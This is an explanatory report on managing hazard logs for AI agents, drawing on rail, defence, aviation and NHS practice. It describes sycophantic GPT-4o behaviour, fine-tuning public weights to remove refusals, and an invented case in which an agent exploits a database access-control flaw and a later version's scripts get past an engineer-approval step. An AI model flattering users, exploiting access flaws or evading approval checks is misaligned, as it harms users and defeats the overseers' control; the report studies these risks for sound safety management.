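|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a new scaffold or prompting method | The old failures may reflect the old method | Private methods, including those of attackers |
| The price of computation falls | The same money buys more attempts | Abilities that need a new idea and not just more attempts |
| Someone reports a new ability in the same model | It may directly disprove a ground for closure | Findings that nobody has published yet |
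| The company raises its own limits or adds a tool | The tests no longer match the service | Discoveries about the system as it was |

Triggers are easy to write down, but someone has to watch for them, and many will be false alarms. A team that re-tested Opus 4.5 because of Claude Code might have found no difference, as METR did. It makes sense to start with a small re-test, perhaps 30 of the tasks, run with the new scaffold and a large budget. A single success would be enough to reopen an entry that the team had closed as not credible, though 30 failures would be too few to close a new entry.

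A trigger based on price needs a specific threshold, or nobody will notice when prices cross it. According to AISI, Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $10 an attempt and a 1% success rate, each success costs $1,000 on average. If an entry assumes that no attacker would spend more than $200 per success, the team should reopen it by the time an attempt costs $2. Price matters less directly when an agent causes harm by accident, but cheaper computation may encourage the company to raise the agent's limits.

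None of these methods would reliably have warned of the HAWK attack. Few teams would schedule a $100,000 search for one flaw, the scaffold was Anthropic's own, and the public heard nothing until July. For a company with one agent, a small test after each trigger and a fuller one every year would probably be a reasonable use of money. Wide margins matter most when the team could do little after a discovery.

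### When anyone can have the weights

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can respond to a reopened entry by limiting attempts, blocking a type of request, restricting access to customers it has checked, or withdrawing the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and it cannot apply any of these measures to the copies. People who hold a copy decide whether to run a filter, and they can fine-tune the model to stop it refusing requests.

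*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) tested whether five models could break cryptographic schemes. GLM-5.2, the only one with public weights, broke 32 of the 49 schemes with a known practical attack. The best model, Claude Mythos 5, broke 42. Some successes may have come from attacks the models had read about in training. When models failed, they had typically identified the right kind of weakness but ran out of budget before producing working code. GLM-5.2 may therefore be able to break some of the remaining 17 schemes with only more computation, which anyone with the weights can buy.

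The remaining controls are outside the model. HAWK's designers protected future users by withdrawing the scheme, and that works whichever model an attacker has. They could do so easily because nobody depended on HAWK yet. Fluri and colleagues point out that replacing cryptography already in hardware and firmware takes years.

A developer that has published a model's weights may reopen an entry and have no control of its own to apply. It should keep the entry open and record whom it has warned and what they can do. It could argue that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), but that does not excuse an intolerable risk, and the developer gave up its best controls when it published the weights. Before publication, it should assume that users will have any tool, far larger budgets and the ability to fine-tune, and leave a much wider margin than for a hosted model.

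Public weights help with hazard logs because outsiders can re-test exactly the same version for years, and a company that runs its own copy knows that the developer has not quietly changed it.

### Whether such an entry was ever closed

Some entries that a new scaffold can reopen were never really closed. If a team closes an entry only because its testers could not get the model to do something, and other people's methods are improving every few months, the closure means little more than that no one has reported a problem yet. The team should keep that entry open until it has a control to rely on.

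Other entries are more robust because they rest on a control, such as the limit on the coding agent's account, and a new scaffold is only a reason to look for ways around that control. Closures in conventional engineering are also limited in scope. UNISIG's closure of H0037, for example, covers only some pairings of railway equipment. If a better elicitation method appears, whoever accepted the risk needs to decide again whether to accept it, though the original decision may still have been sound.

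Before closing an entry, the team can check how many of the past year's new scaffolds would have made it reopen the entry. If most would have, the entry is not ready to close. If an entry reopens twice for the same reason, the team should find different grounds for closing it instead of running the same test a third time.

### H-017 reopens

On 14 September 2026, the company's tools team installs scaffold release 2.4, which allows the agent fifty attempts at a task instead of ten. The administrator therefore reopens H-017, and the testers repeat E-12 with the new limit. Model version 4.1, with the same weights as before, exploits a flaw in the database's access controls in 6 of the 300 tasks. In normal use, this would happen about once every 50 days, twice the rate the operations director accepted. The administrator changes cause (d) from "not considered credible" to "demonstrated", and the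 tools team restores the ten-attempt limit while the database team works on the flaw.

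## Reopening entries when the model or its safeguards are updated

A developer decides when to release an update, so it can review the affected entries first. When an unchanged model turns out to be capable of more, by contrast, the safety team often learns of it late and from someone else. Reviewing entries before each update can be a lot of work, because new weights can put almost every entry about an agent in doubt, and a developer may change the weights, the system prompt or the safeguards many times a year.

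### The defence rules for a change

The Ministry of Defence's Def Stan 00-056 requires a contractor's safety management plan to describe in advance how the contractor will identify and assess the safety impact of any change, planned or unplanned. The ministry considers this most important once equipment is in service, when operational circumstances can force unplanned changes. An AI team might face the same problem if an engineer raises an agent's limits to get a failed ordering system running again.

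The contractor also has to plan for changes it can foresee, such as parts going out of production, new technology and new laws. An AI team can foresee that the developer will eventually retire the team's current model, and can set aside time to test the replacement. The ministry points out that new technology can make a design option practicable after engineers have discarded it, so an update can undermine an ALARP argument without making anything more dangerous. If a team rejected a control because the old model was too slow to work with it, and the new model is fast enough, the team has to reconsider that control.

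When a system changes, the contractor must keep it at least as safe as the original design intended. The contractor updates the hazard analysis as necessary and reviews the safety case. If the change has made the system less safe, the contractor must propose, agree and make further design changes. An AI team would have to compare the updated system with the safety requirements linked to its hazard log.

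The ministry adds a note for contractors who use fast-paced methods such as DevOps, in which the same team writes and runs the software and releases small changes often. The ministry says change management needs "greater emphasis to preserve safety" and suggests that automated or highly efficient ways of updating safely might help contractors keep up the pace. It doesn't relax any requirements or say what contractors should do when releases arrive faster than anyone can review them.

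The contractor then supplies instructions for installing the change safely, monitors any later changes it can see, and warns the people affected if one might harm safety. Its installation plan must cover the changeover and, as far as is reasonably practicable, how to return to the previous configuration. For an AI service, returning to it means restoring the whole build state. A team that restores last month's weights but keeps this month's system prompt and safeguard model may be running a combination that nobody has tested.

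Contractors must also remove temporary modifications once they have a permanent solution. This is easy to neglect in software, where an emergency filter can stay in place for years. Later tests may then pass only because of a filter that nobody recorded as a control.

In principle, the Ministry of Defence wants the safety documents for a build state amended immediately, but it accepts that someone has to judge whether an amendment is necessary. Updating the documents costs money, while leaving them unchanged makes the safety argument less accurate and may lead to a wrong estimate of the risk.

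Once the change is in service, the contractor collects data on use, errors, failures, incidents and near misses, and reviews the safety case against that data. It looks for individual events and longer trends, such as a risk significantly higher than the estimate or people using the system outside its declared limits. Suppose an AI team accepted a risk based on an estimate that its agent would make an unauthorised change once in 100 days. If the agent makes two in the first 30 days after an update, the estimate is probably wrong, because at a true rate of one in 100 days the chance of two or more in 30 days is only about 4%. The team should reopen the entry without waiting for a third.

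### Which changes are significant

British rail law requires whoever proposes a change to classify it before any full assessment. The Office of Rail and Road's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024), a guide from the regulator, explains how this works on the main railway network. The proposer first decides whether the change affects safety and, if it does, whether it is significant. A significant change needs a formal risk management process, which an independent body assesses. For other changes that affect safety, the proposer can rely on the risk assessments that other laws require. In every case, the proposer must record how it reached its decision.

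The law gives six criteria but no thresholds and no order for using them. The Office of Rail and Road suggests starting with the accumulation of small changes, which the law calls "additionality", because this determines what the proposer is assessing. The proposer adds together the safety-related changes since the last full assessment, or since the rules took effect in May 2013 if that is later. It may not split a significant change into smaller ones to avoid the process.

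The proposer next assesses the change's novelty and complexity to judge how uncertain the outcome is. A technique counts as novel if it is new to the organisation, even if others have used it for years. The proposer weighs this uncertainty against the worst credible consequence of failure, taking into account any barriers outside the system. If the answer is still unclear, the proposer considers whether it could monitor and reverse the change.

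The same criteria work reasonably well for the three main kinds of AI update:

| Criterion | New system prompt | New safeguard model | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence of failure | The agent ignores a limit it used to observe, though its account permissions still apply | Harmful actions get through, which is worst where no other barrier remains | The agent may do any harm that its access allows |
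| Novelty | Low for a reworded instruction, high for a new task | High if the team has never used this kind of safeguard | High, because nobody has used these weights in service |
| Complexity | The edit is short, but its effect on the model is hard to predict | It is one component, but many entries may depend on it | Nobody can trace the changed numbers to requirements |
| Monitoring | The team can compare the agent's actions before and after | The team can easily count what the safeguard blocks, but not what it misses | The team can track known behaviours, but a new ability may show no sign until the agent uses it |
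| Reversibility | Someone can restore the old text in minutes | Easy if the team has kept the old safeguard and it suits the current model | Possible only while the old weights are still available |
| Accumulation | Dozens of small edits since the last full review | Repeated changes to the score at which it blocks an action | Several training changes in one release |

New weights are almost always a significant change for an agent with access to anything important. A new safeguard model is usually significant if it is the last barrier before an accident. Edits to the system prompt are harder to judge because most are trivial, but one caused the Grok incident.

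Some of the easy answers in the table can be misleading. The Office of Rail and Road warns that monitoring equipment is not enough without a procedure for someone to notice the warnings and react in time. A daily report would not meet this criterion for an agent that can delete records in seconds. The regulator also says that engineers can seldom restore a railway to its earlier state, so it defines reversibility more broadly, as the ability to step in before harm occurs or to limit it. AI teams can often restore the old version within a day, but doing so does not recover the deleted records.

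Updates can each add a small risk that a team doesn't notice until the total is large. Suppose each of twelve updates raises the rate of a harmful behaviour by 10%. Few tests would detect any one of these increases, but together they more than triple the rate (1.1^12 ≈ 3.1). A team that compares each version only with the one before would probably miss this, so it should also compare the new version with the last one it reviewed in full.

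The rail rules have a weakness that AI teams should avoid copying. The independent body assesses how the proposer manages the risk of a significant change, but it cannot question a decision that a change is not significant. The regulator may check how a railway company made that decision. An AI developer may have no such regulator, so it would be safer for someone outside the team that wants to release an update to decide whether the update is significant.

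### The 737 MAX: a higher limit and the same rating

Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). In some conditions during manual flight, it lowered the aircraft's nose by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Boeing originally limited this movement to 0.6 degrees, but during development it extended the function to lower speeds and raised the limit to as much as 2.5 degrees. Indonesia's accident report found that this caused "a much greater movement of the stabilizer" than the original safety assessment document specified (quoted in Anchorage Daily News, 2019).

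On 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, false readings from a sensor activated MCAS shortly after take-off on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

Boeing did reassess the hazard after deciding on the change in March 2016, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator. Pilots evaluated the hazard again in a motion simulator and rated the larger movement at low speed as only minor. Boeing kept the hazard's classification as "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". It reasoned that the high-speed case, which had hardly changed, was still the worst and so still determined the rating.

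In AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned*, a spokesman for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, gives a different account. He said the change had not triggered an additional safety assessment because it did not affect the most critical phase of flight. The investigators' account is more convincing because they had reviewed Boeing's safety analysis. It is also more useful for keeping a hazard log, because it shows how a team can review an entry after a change and still miss the problem.

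In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, and the pilots corrected it. According to the NTSB, Boeing did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause the movement. The same fault would also have set off a stall warning that shakes the control column, and alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and react immediately, but the pilots on the accident flights were dealing with several warnings at once and did not respond that way.

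The higher limit had made that assumption more important. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives the stabiliser's speed as 0.27 degrees per second and the assumed pilot response time as four seconds. The stabiliser would therefore move about 1.1 degrees before the pilot responded (0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1), which Boeing thought manageable. If the pilot did nothing, a single activation would have stopped at 0.6 degrees under the old limit but could continue for about nine seconds under the new one.

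A log that recorded only the rating would have shown "major" both before and after the change. An AI team reviewing an entry after an update should therefore check whether each assumption in it now matters more. For example, if an update lets an agent make changes ten times as fast, the assumption that an engineer will notice a mistake in time needs new evidence, even if the agent makes no more mistakes than before.

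Boeing also did not consistently update its hazard assessments as the design changed, and its certification plans did not describe the extension of MCAS to lower speeds, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. The aviation news service AIN (2020) reports that government auditors found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not. The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General later concluded that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident.

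### GPT-4o: good test results and uneasy testers

Before OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, some of its testers noticed that something was wrong. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, besides flattering users, the model could validate their doubts, fuel their anger or urge them to act on impulse.

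OpenAI usually tested many small training changes separately, combined them, and evaluated the resulting model before release. One change in this update added a reward signal (a score that steers the model during training) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The combined model generally did well in automated evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users.

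Expert testers also talked to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI weighed a few testers' unease against good figures and released the update because the users who tried it had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call".

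OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The rollback was quick, but it could not reverse anything that people had done on the model's advice in the meantime.

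OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it proactively. Under the rail criteria, it would have looked significant, because it combined several changes, included a new reward signal and went to hundreds of millions of people. A full review might still have missed the problem, since OpenAI evaluated the combined model but had no test for this behaviour.

A hazard log could have helped with that gap. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A log with an entry for sycophancy would have listed that signal as the main control. A reviewer could then have seen that the update affected the control and that no test would show whether it still worked. Managers might still have released the model, but they would have had to accept a specific risk instead of overruling a vague feeling.

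OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavioural problems block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the metrics look good. It also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Expecting surprises is sensible, but it does not help a team decide how much of its hazard log to review for each update.

### Why a safeguard update affects other entries

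The new reward signal weakened a control that nobody had meant to change. Updates to safeguards can also weaken controls unintentionally, even when they are meant to make the system safer.

The simplest reason is that one safeguard often supports many entries. Suppose a company uses a model to screen its agent's commands, and the developer retrains it to catch more attempts to misuse the network. The company tests both versions on 1,000 harmful commands, with these invented results:

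| | Network misuse (900 commands) | Unauthorised database changes (100 commands) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 810 | 98 | 908 |
| New version catches | 873 | 80 | 953 |

The new version improves the overall rate from 90.8% to 95.3%, but it misses 20 of the database commands instead of 2. The team should reopen any entry that relies on the safeguard to stop database changes, even though the update was about something else. It will notice the decline only if it looks at the results for each hazard separately.

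An update can also remove protection that existed by accident. For example, the old safeguard might have blocked every script longer than 200 lines because it could not process them properly, until engineers complained and the developer fixed the fault. If long scripts were also the most likely to damage data, the fault had been working as a control that nobody had recorded in the log.

A stricter safeguard can cause problems by changing how people and the agent behave. If it sends an engineer 60 commands a day to approve instead of 10, the engineer may stop reading them, which weakens the control in every entry that relies on human approval. If it blocks the agent's usual way of completing a task, the agent may try another, which may pass through a system with fewer controls.

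A team therefore cannot limit its review to the hazard that an update was meant to address. The Joint Authorities Technical Review similarly found that an aircraft certification process focused on the change and the "areas affected by the change" may overlook how a seemingly small change can affect the whole system, including the crew.

### The cost of reviewing every release

Suppose an AI team follows the links from an update and finds 60 affected entries. If an engineer needs three hours to review each one, the full review takes 180 hours, or about five weeks of one person's time. With a similar release every two weeks, the team would need 4,680 hours a year, which is almost three full-time engineers at 1,600 working hours each.

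The team could review a random sample of 12 entries, which would take 36 hours. If the update has invalidated three of the 60, the chance that the sample includes none of them is:

(48 / 60) × (47 / 59) × (46 / 58) ≈ 0.51

The team would therefore miss the problem entirely about half the time, or 80% of the time if only one entry were wrong. Sampling can show whether reviewers are working properly or whether much of the log is out of date, but it is a poor way to find a few serious mistakes. The team would do better to choose the entries with the worst accidents and the fewest controls independent of the updated component.

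The remaining option is automated regression testing, in which software repeats old tests on each new version and reports any that now fail. Suppose 45 of the 60 entries have suitable tests, and an engineer needs 12 minutes to check each set of results, or 9 hours in all. The other 15 entries still need three hours each, so the total is 54 hours, plus the cost of running the model.

| Method | Hours per release | What it can miss |
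|---|---|---|
| Full re-review | 180 | Hazards with no entry, and assumptions that every reviewer shares |
| Random sample of 12 entries | 36 | Any invalid entry outside the sample |
| Automated tests, with manual review where there are none | 54 | Behaviour that no test covers, small increases in a rate, and new ways of causing an old hazard |

A full re-review can miss a wrong assumption, as it did when Boeing's engineers and pilots re-evaluated their hazard. An engineer who has to read 60 entries every two weeks is also likely to start approving them from memory.

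Automated tests avoid the problem of human fatigue, but they can fail to detect a real change. Suppose an update doubles the rate of a harmful behaviour from 0.5% to 1% of tasks. In 300 trials, the old version would produce 1.5 events on average and the new one 3. The old version would produce three or more by chance about 19% of the time, so a result of three would not show that anything had changed. The tests also check only for problems the team had already thought of, which is why OpenAI's automated evaluations missed the change in GPT-4o.

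The team could use the significance test to combine these methods. If four of the year's 26 releases contain new weights, the team could review all 60 entries for those four and use automated tests, with manual review where necessary, for the other 22. This would take 1,908 hours a year (4 × 180 + 22 × 54), or the work of about 1.2 people. A major change to a safeguard would also need the full review, so the real figure would be somewhat higher. For every release, someone should also use the new version without a script and add anything odd to the holding list, since that is how OpenAI's testers came closest to finding the problem.

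If even this is too much, the team can release less often or rely more on controls that updates do not affect, such as account permissions. If it leaves entries marked "closed" without reviewing them, the log will describe a system the company no longer runs.

### H-017 after a model update

By 12 October 2026, the database team has fixed the flaw and the testers have repeated E-12 without seeing an exploit. The operations director therefore accepts the remaining risk, and the administrator closes H-017 again for version 4.1. On 16 November, the developer moves its customers to version 4.2, so the administrator reopens the entry. The tools team then finds that some of the new model's scripts get past the approval step. The company switches back to version 4.1 with its previous settings and safeguards, and the administrator records H-017 as closed for that build state and open for version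 4.2.

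## Passing hazards between model developers and deployers

When the developer moved its customers to version 4.2, the company in the invented example had to find out for itself that some of the new model's scripts got past its approval step. The developer may have known that version 4.2 wrote more scripts, but it could not have known that this customer's approval step could miss them. Each organisation had only part of the information needed to recognise the problem.

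With general-purpose models, knowledge of hazards will often be split, because the developer knows the model and the deployer, the organisation that puts it to work, knows how it is used. A single log would have to contain the developer's trade secrets and the details of every customer's network, so each side will keep its own log and needs a reliable way to pass hazards to the other.

### Assumptions and application conditions

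Railway suppliers and operators have the same problem, and Abbott Risk Consulting gives rules for two kinds of statement they exchange. An assumption is something a supplier takes to be true about the rest of the world. For example, the designers of an electric train assume that the supply voltage will stay within certain limits. An application condition restricts how others may use, operate, maintain or dispose of the product, for example by requiring regular inspections.

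Whoever makes an assumption has to check whether it is true, which may mean asking another organisation to confirm it. If it is false, they have to re-estimate the risk and reduce it if necessary. Suppliers should also look for assumptions that other people make about their products, including unwritten ones. The supplier either adopts each assumption as a requirement or tells the people relying on it that it will not do so. For instance, deployers might assume that a model will keep refusing whatever it refused last month. A developer that does not intend to guarantee this should tell them.

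Before setting an application condition, the supplier should consider whether a design change could make it unnecessary. Otherwise, the supplier passes the condition to the people who must comply with it, perhaps in a manual or a safety report. The condition stays open until the recipient confirms that they understand it and accept responsibility for it. A supplier that cannot reach the right person may pass the condition to someone who can assign it, as long as someone is always responsible for it.

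The recipient treats a safety-related condition as one of its own safety requirements. If it cannot meet the condition, it has to work out how that affects the risk. Both sides can record each condition in or alongside their hazard logs, with a reference number, the source, the party that has to meet it and the related hazard.

Abbott Risk Consulting prefers to manage assumptions through standards where possible. On a standard-gauge railway, the people responsible for the trains and the track each show that they comply with the standard, so neither has to ask the other what the gauge is. AI developers and deployers have few standards this exact, so they have to state more of their assumptions one by one.

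### How railways transfer a hazard

The law already requires some of this for significant changes to the main railway. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) requires an organisation that cannot control a hazard alone to tell another relevant organisation, so that they can find a solution together. The first organisation may regard the hazard as controlled only when the other has evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on the solution. Britain kept the regulation in amended form after leaving the EU.

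The proposer of the change coordinates this work and must find a solution if the parties cannot agree. The proposer must not give an organisation a safety requirement that goes beyond what that organisation is responsible for and can control. Several organisations may keep separate hazard records, but the Office of Rail and Road expects the proposer to coordinate an overall one. The regulator also says the parties may need to write a transfer into their contracts.

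Crossrail, the project that built London's Elizabeth line, kept its contractors' hazards in one database. Sutherland and James (2016), in *Engineering Safety Management Hazard Management Procedure*, give the principle behind its transfers: the party best able to control a hazard gets the task of closing it. The steps appear in James (2016), in *Project Wide Hazard Record Process*:

1. The contractor changes the entry's status to "Transfer Request" and names the proposed recipient.
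2. Crossrail's system safety manager agrees the transfer with the parties and records their agreement.
3. The manager changes the status to "Transferred", and the old entry gains a link to the recipient's entry.

A contractor could also keep the hazard and transfer a single control. Crossrail then checked whether the recipient already had that control in its own part of the database. If not, Crossrail could create an "orphan control measure" there, which the recipient managed until it had the evidence to close the measure. The remaining risk was then updated in every linked hazard.

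Contractors could ask to close a hazard once they had put in place all the controls they could and other parties had accepted the rest. If a control depended on future maintenance or an operating procedure, Crossrail wanted evidence that the future operator had accepted it, partly to stop designers from leaving operators with an unreasonable amount of work. A review panel moved such hazards to a separate file for the operators, but the contractors still had to prepare the manuals, procedures and training.

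Under these rules, a contractor's entry could be closed when the operator had accepted a procedure but not yet begun to follow it. The regulation has the same gap, because it requires an evaluation and an agreement but not a working control. The Ministry of Defence is stricter and keeps a hazard open until someone confirms that every action is complete. An AI developer could combine the two approaches by marking its entry "transferred" when a customer accepts a condition, and "closed" only when the customer reports that the control works.

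Crossrail also had advantages that AI developers lack. Everyone with access to the database could read all of it, and one client had the authority to approve transfers and settle disputes. No client has equivalent authority over a model developer and its thousands of customers.

### Two logs for one product in the NHS

The NHS in England expects both developers and deployers to manage hazards, including for products built on language models. Standard DCB0129 covers manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that deploy them. The NHS introduced both in 2009. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the current versions are DCB0129 4.2 and DCB0160 3.2, both from 2018.

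Under DCB0129, a manufacturer manages clinical risk, keeps safety documents and appoints a clinical safety officer. A deploying organisation does its own clinical risk assessment and checks that the manufacturer complies with DCB0129. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* advises against adopting a product that does not meet the standards.

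NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to submit a hazard log that follows each hazard from detection to monitoring, with version control or timestamps. Suppliers' documents must also be good enough for deployers to base an informed risk assessment on. Handing over the log may not be enough for this. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025) reports that people the firm trains to use the standards interpret two headings in the NHS log template, "Initial Clinical Risk" and "Existing Controls", in many different ways. A hospital could therefore think a supplier's risk rating covers the product alone when the supplier has already assumed that hospital staff will catch the errors.

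Ambient scribes are AI products that turn a conversation between clinician and patient into a draft note or letter. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that 27 are in use and that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found scribes mistranscribing drugs and diagnoses. NHS England plans to publish example hazard logs as part of its guidance for 2026 and 2027, according to NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*. In the meantime, this invented pair of entries shows how a manufacturer and a doctors' practice might divide one of those hazards:

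| | Manufacturer's log | Practice's log |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The scribe has put the wrong drug in a draft note | The patient's record contains the wrong drug |
| Own control | The software highlights drug names it is unsure of | A clinician checks every drug before saving the note |
| Relies on the other side for | A clinician reading each draft (application condition) | Highlighting that still works after an update (assumption) |
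| Reason to reopen | Practices report that clinicians save drafts unread | The manufacturer changes the speech model |

Suppose the scribe gets a drug wrong in one note in 500, and clinicians catch 90% of these errors. One note in 5,000 will then enter the record with the wrong drug. A practice that writes 200 notes a day will record one such error every 25 working days. If clinicians come to trust the scribe and catch only 60%, the practice will record one about every six working days. The software has not changed, and the manufacturer's own tests would not detect the difference.

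Tim Cooper, a GP and clinical safety officer at the scribe maker Heidi, argues in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026) that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically. He is asking his company's customers to do more of the work, but the request is reasonable because the clinician, unlike the manufacturer, was in the room. The manufacturer should make this request an application condition and find out whether practices accept it, including the time it takes.

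NHS England acknowledges that the current NHS standards do not adequately address AI, and the focus groups it held in 2025 wanted stronger monitoring of products in use. Health and care bodies only have to "have regard to" the standards, but legal changes in 2025 and 2026 allow future versions to make compliance mandatory, including for IT suppliers. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

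NHS England issued the second version of its scribe guidance in March 2026. The law firm Ashfords' *AI‑enabled ambient scribing in the NHS* (2026) describes it as a high-level overview for senior technology staff. NHS England's separate *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* says that a product intended to support diagnosis or treatment is a medical device, and tells NHS organisations to pay close attention to what their chosen product can do. An update that adds suggested diagnoses could therefore change which rules apply, so the hospital would need to know about it beforehand.

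National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the government accepted 44 recommendations on regulating AI in healthcare. The recommendations include monitoring AI medical devices throughout their lives, but this may not help with AI scribes that are not medical devices.

The two standards are also written for two parties, a manufacturer and a deployer, but a scribe maker may have built its product on another company's general-purpose model. The model's developer does not make a health IT system, so it probably has no duties under either standard. The scribe maker then has to collect whatever conditions the developer sets and turn them into instructions a hospital can follow.

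### Usage policies are weak application conditions

Most of those conditions will be in a usage policy, the developer's rules on what customers may do with its models. Like a list of application conditions, a usage policy restricts use and passes from supplier to user, but customers usually accept the whole policy at once when they open an account. The person who accepts it may work in purchasing, and the engineer who connects the model to a live database two years later may never have read it.

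Usage policies mostly forbid purposes, such as fraud, whereas an application condition would describe what the developer's safety claim depends on, such as a person approving every command that changes live data. It would also name the related hazard, so that a customer who could not comply would know which risk had increased. A customer's acceptance of a policy may give the developer grounds to close the account, but it is not evidence that the customer has any control in place.

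Asking every customer to confirm every condition would be impractical. A developer with 20,000 business customers and 15 conditions would need 300,000 confirmations, most of them from people who had not read the conditions. The developer could instead ask for confirmation only when a condition becomes relevant. For example, when a customer first gives an agent a tool that can alter data, the developer could ask a named person to confirm the two or three conditions that apply. If the developer asked for a fact, such as the date the customer last restored a backup, answering would take more thought than ticking a box.

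Following Abbott Risk Consulting's advice, the developer should first try to make the condition unnecessary. For example, its scaffold could refuse to run commands that change data until the customer has set up an approval step. Some customers would object that they already have a safer arrangement. The developer could let them turn the restriction off if they accept the condition in writing.

### Changes that the other side cannot see

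A developer can change a hosted model without proactively telling its customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. A customer can reduce this problem by using a fixed version, if the developer offers one, but the developer may still change the safeguards around it.

Customers can also repeat the same tests every day, but this is a poor substitute for the developer telling them that the model has changed. Like the regression tests that a team runs on a new release, daily tests can miss small changes and anything the customer did not think to test.

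Deployers also make changes that developers cannot easily see. For example, a developer might close its entry on unauthorised data changes on the condition that agents can only read data. If a customer then gives its agent write access, the closure no longer covers that customer, but the developer need not reopen the entry for everyone else. If a third of its customers have done the same, the condition was unrealistic, and the developer should reopen the entry and look for a control that works for agents with write access.

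### What each side should tell the other

The rail regulation requires anyone who discovers that a safety measure is inadequate to tell the proposer, who must tell the organisation responsible for the measure. That organisation must then inform everyone it knows to be affected, including users of the same measure in other systems. The developer of a hosted model is well placed to do this because it has a list of its customers. If one customer finds a way around a filter, the developer can warn the others that rely on that filter.

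For AI services, the two sides could agree on these notices:

| Who gives notice | When | What to include |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Before a planned model update | The old and new versions, test results for each hazard, any changed conditions, and how long the old version will remain available |
| Developer | On the day of an emergency change to a safeguard | Which hazards it affects, without details that would help an attacker |
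| Developer | As soon as it doubts a closure because of a newly found ability | The version, the elicitation effort involved, and what customers can do in the meantime |
| Deployer | Before using the model in a way that breaks a condition | Which condition, why, and what control it will use instead |
| Deployer | As soon as a developer's safeguard fails | The build state and the relevant activity records, with personal data removed |

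Deployers should not have to report every new tool. If a tool breaks none of the developer's conditions, the deployer can assess it in its own log, using the significant-change test to decide how thorough to be. Reporting every tool would overwhelm the developer and expose details of the deployer's business for little benefit.

Too many notices would be a problem for deployers as well. A company that uses five AI services, each updated every two weeks, would receive 130 notices a year, or one every two working days. It could handle them if each notice listed the reference numbers of the affected conditions, because its log could then flag the linked entries automatically. If a notice announced only "improved performance and safety", an engineer would have to guess which entries were affected.

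Neither side has an obvious commercial reason to volunteer bad news, so these duties belong in the contract. A large bank or a health service could probably negotiate them. A small company usually has to accept the developer's standard terms, and if those don't promise notice of changes, it should assume the model may change at any time. It would then need to rely on its own controls, such as account permissions, or keep the model away from anything important.

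Developers and deployers also need to agree on who can reopen an entry. Each should control only its own log, since neither can judge the other's whole risk. But when one notifies the other of a reason to doubt a shared control, the recipient should reopen its linked entry or record why the notice does not affect it.

### H-017 passes to the company

On 23 November 2026, the developer sends the company application condition AC-12, which requires that, for version 4.2, an engineer approve every script before it runs. The head of the tools team accepts AC-12 on 27 November, so the developer marks its own entry, D-88, "transferred" for this customer. H-017 stays open for version 4.2 until the team has changed and tested the approval step. Once H-017 is closed, only the company's administrator can reopen it. If the developer reopens D-88, it must notify the administrator, who then reopens H-017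 or records why the notice does not affect it.

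## What counts of open, closed and new entries can show

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan. It exploded about six minutes after the first warnings, killing all 14 people on board. The hazard log for the Nimrod fleet already had an entry, H73, for this kind of fire.

### The Nimrod hazard log

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave spent two years investigating the loss for *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct. The manufacturers created the danger in three steps, by fitting the original duct in about 1969, extending the system in about 1979 and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

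Work on the Nimrod safety case, which Haddon-Cave called the best opportunity to catch these flaws, ran from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The hazard log was kept in Cassandra, a database that links hazards to accidents and controls.

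When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These figures overlap because H73 was in both groups. Many of the entries contained only a vague recommendation for further work. According to the review, BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open or unclassified, and gave the impression that the task was complete.

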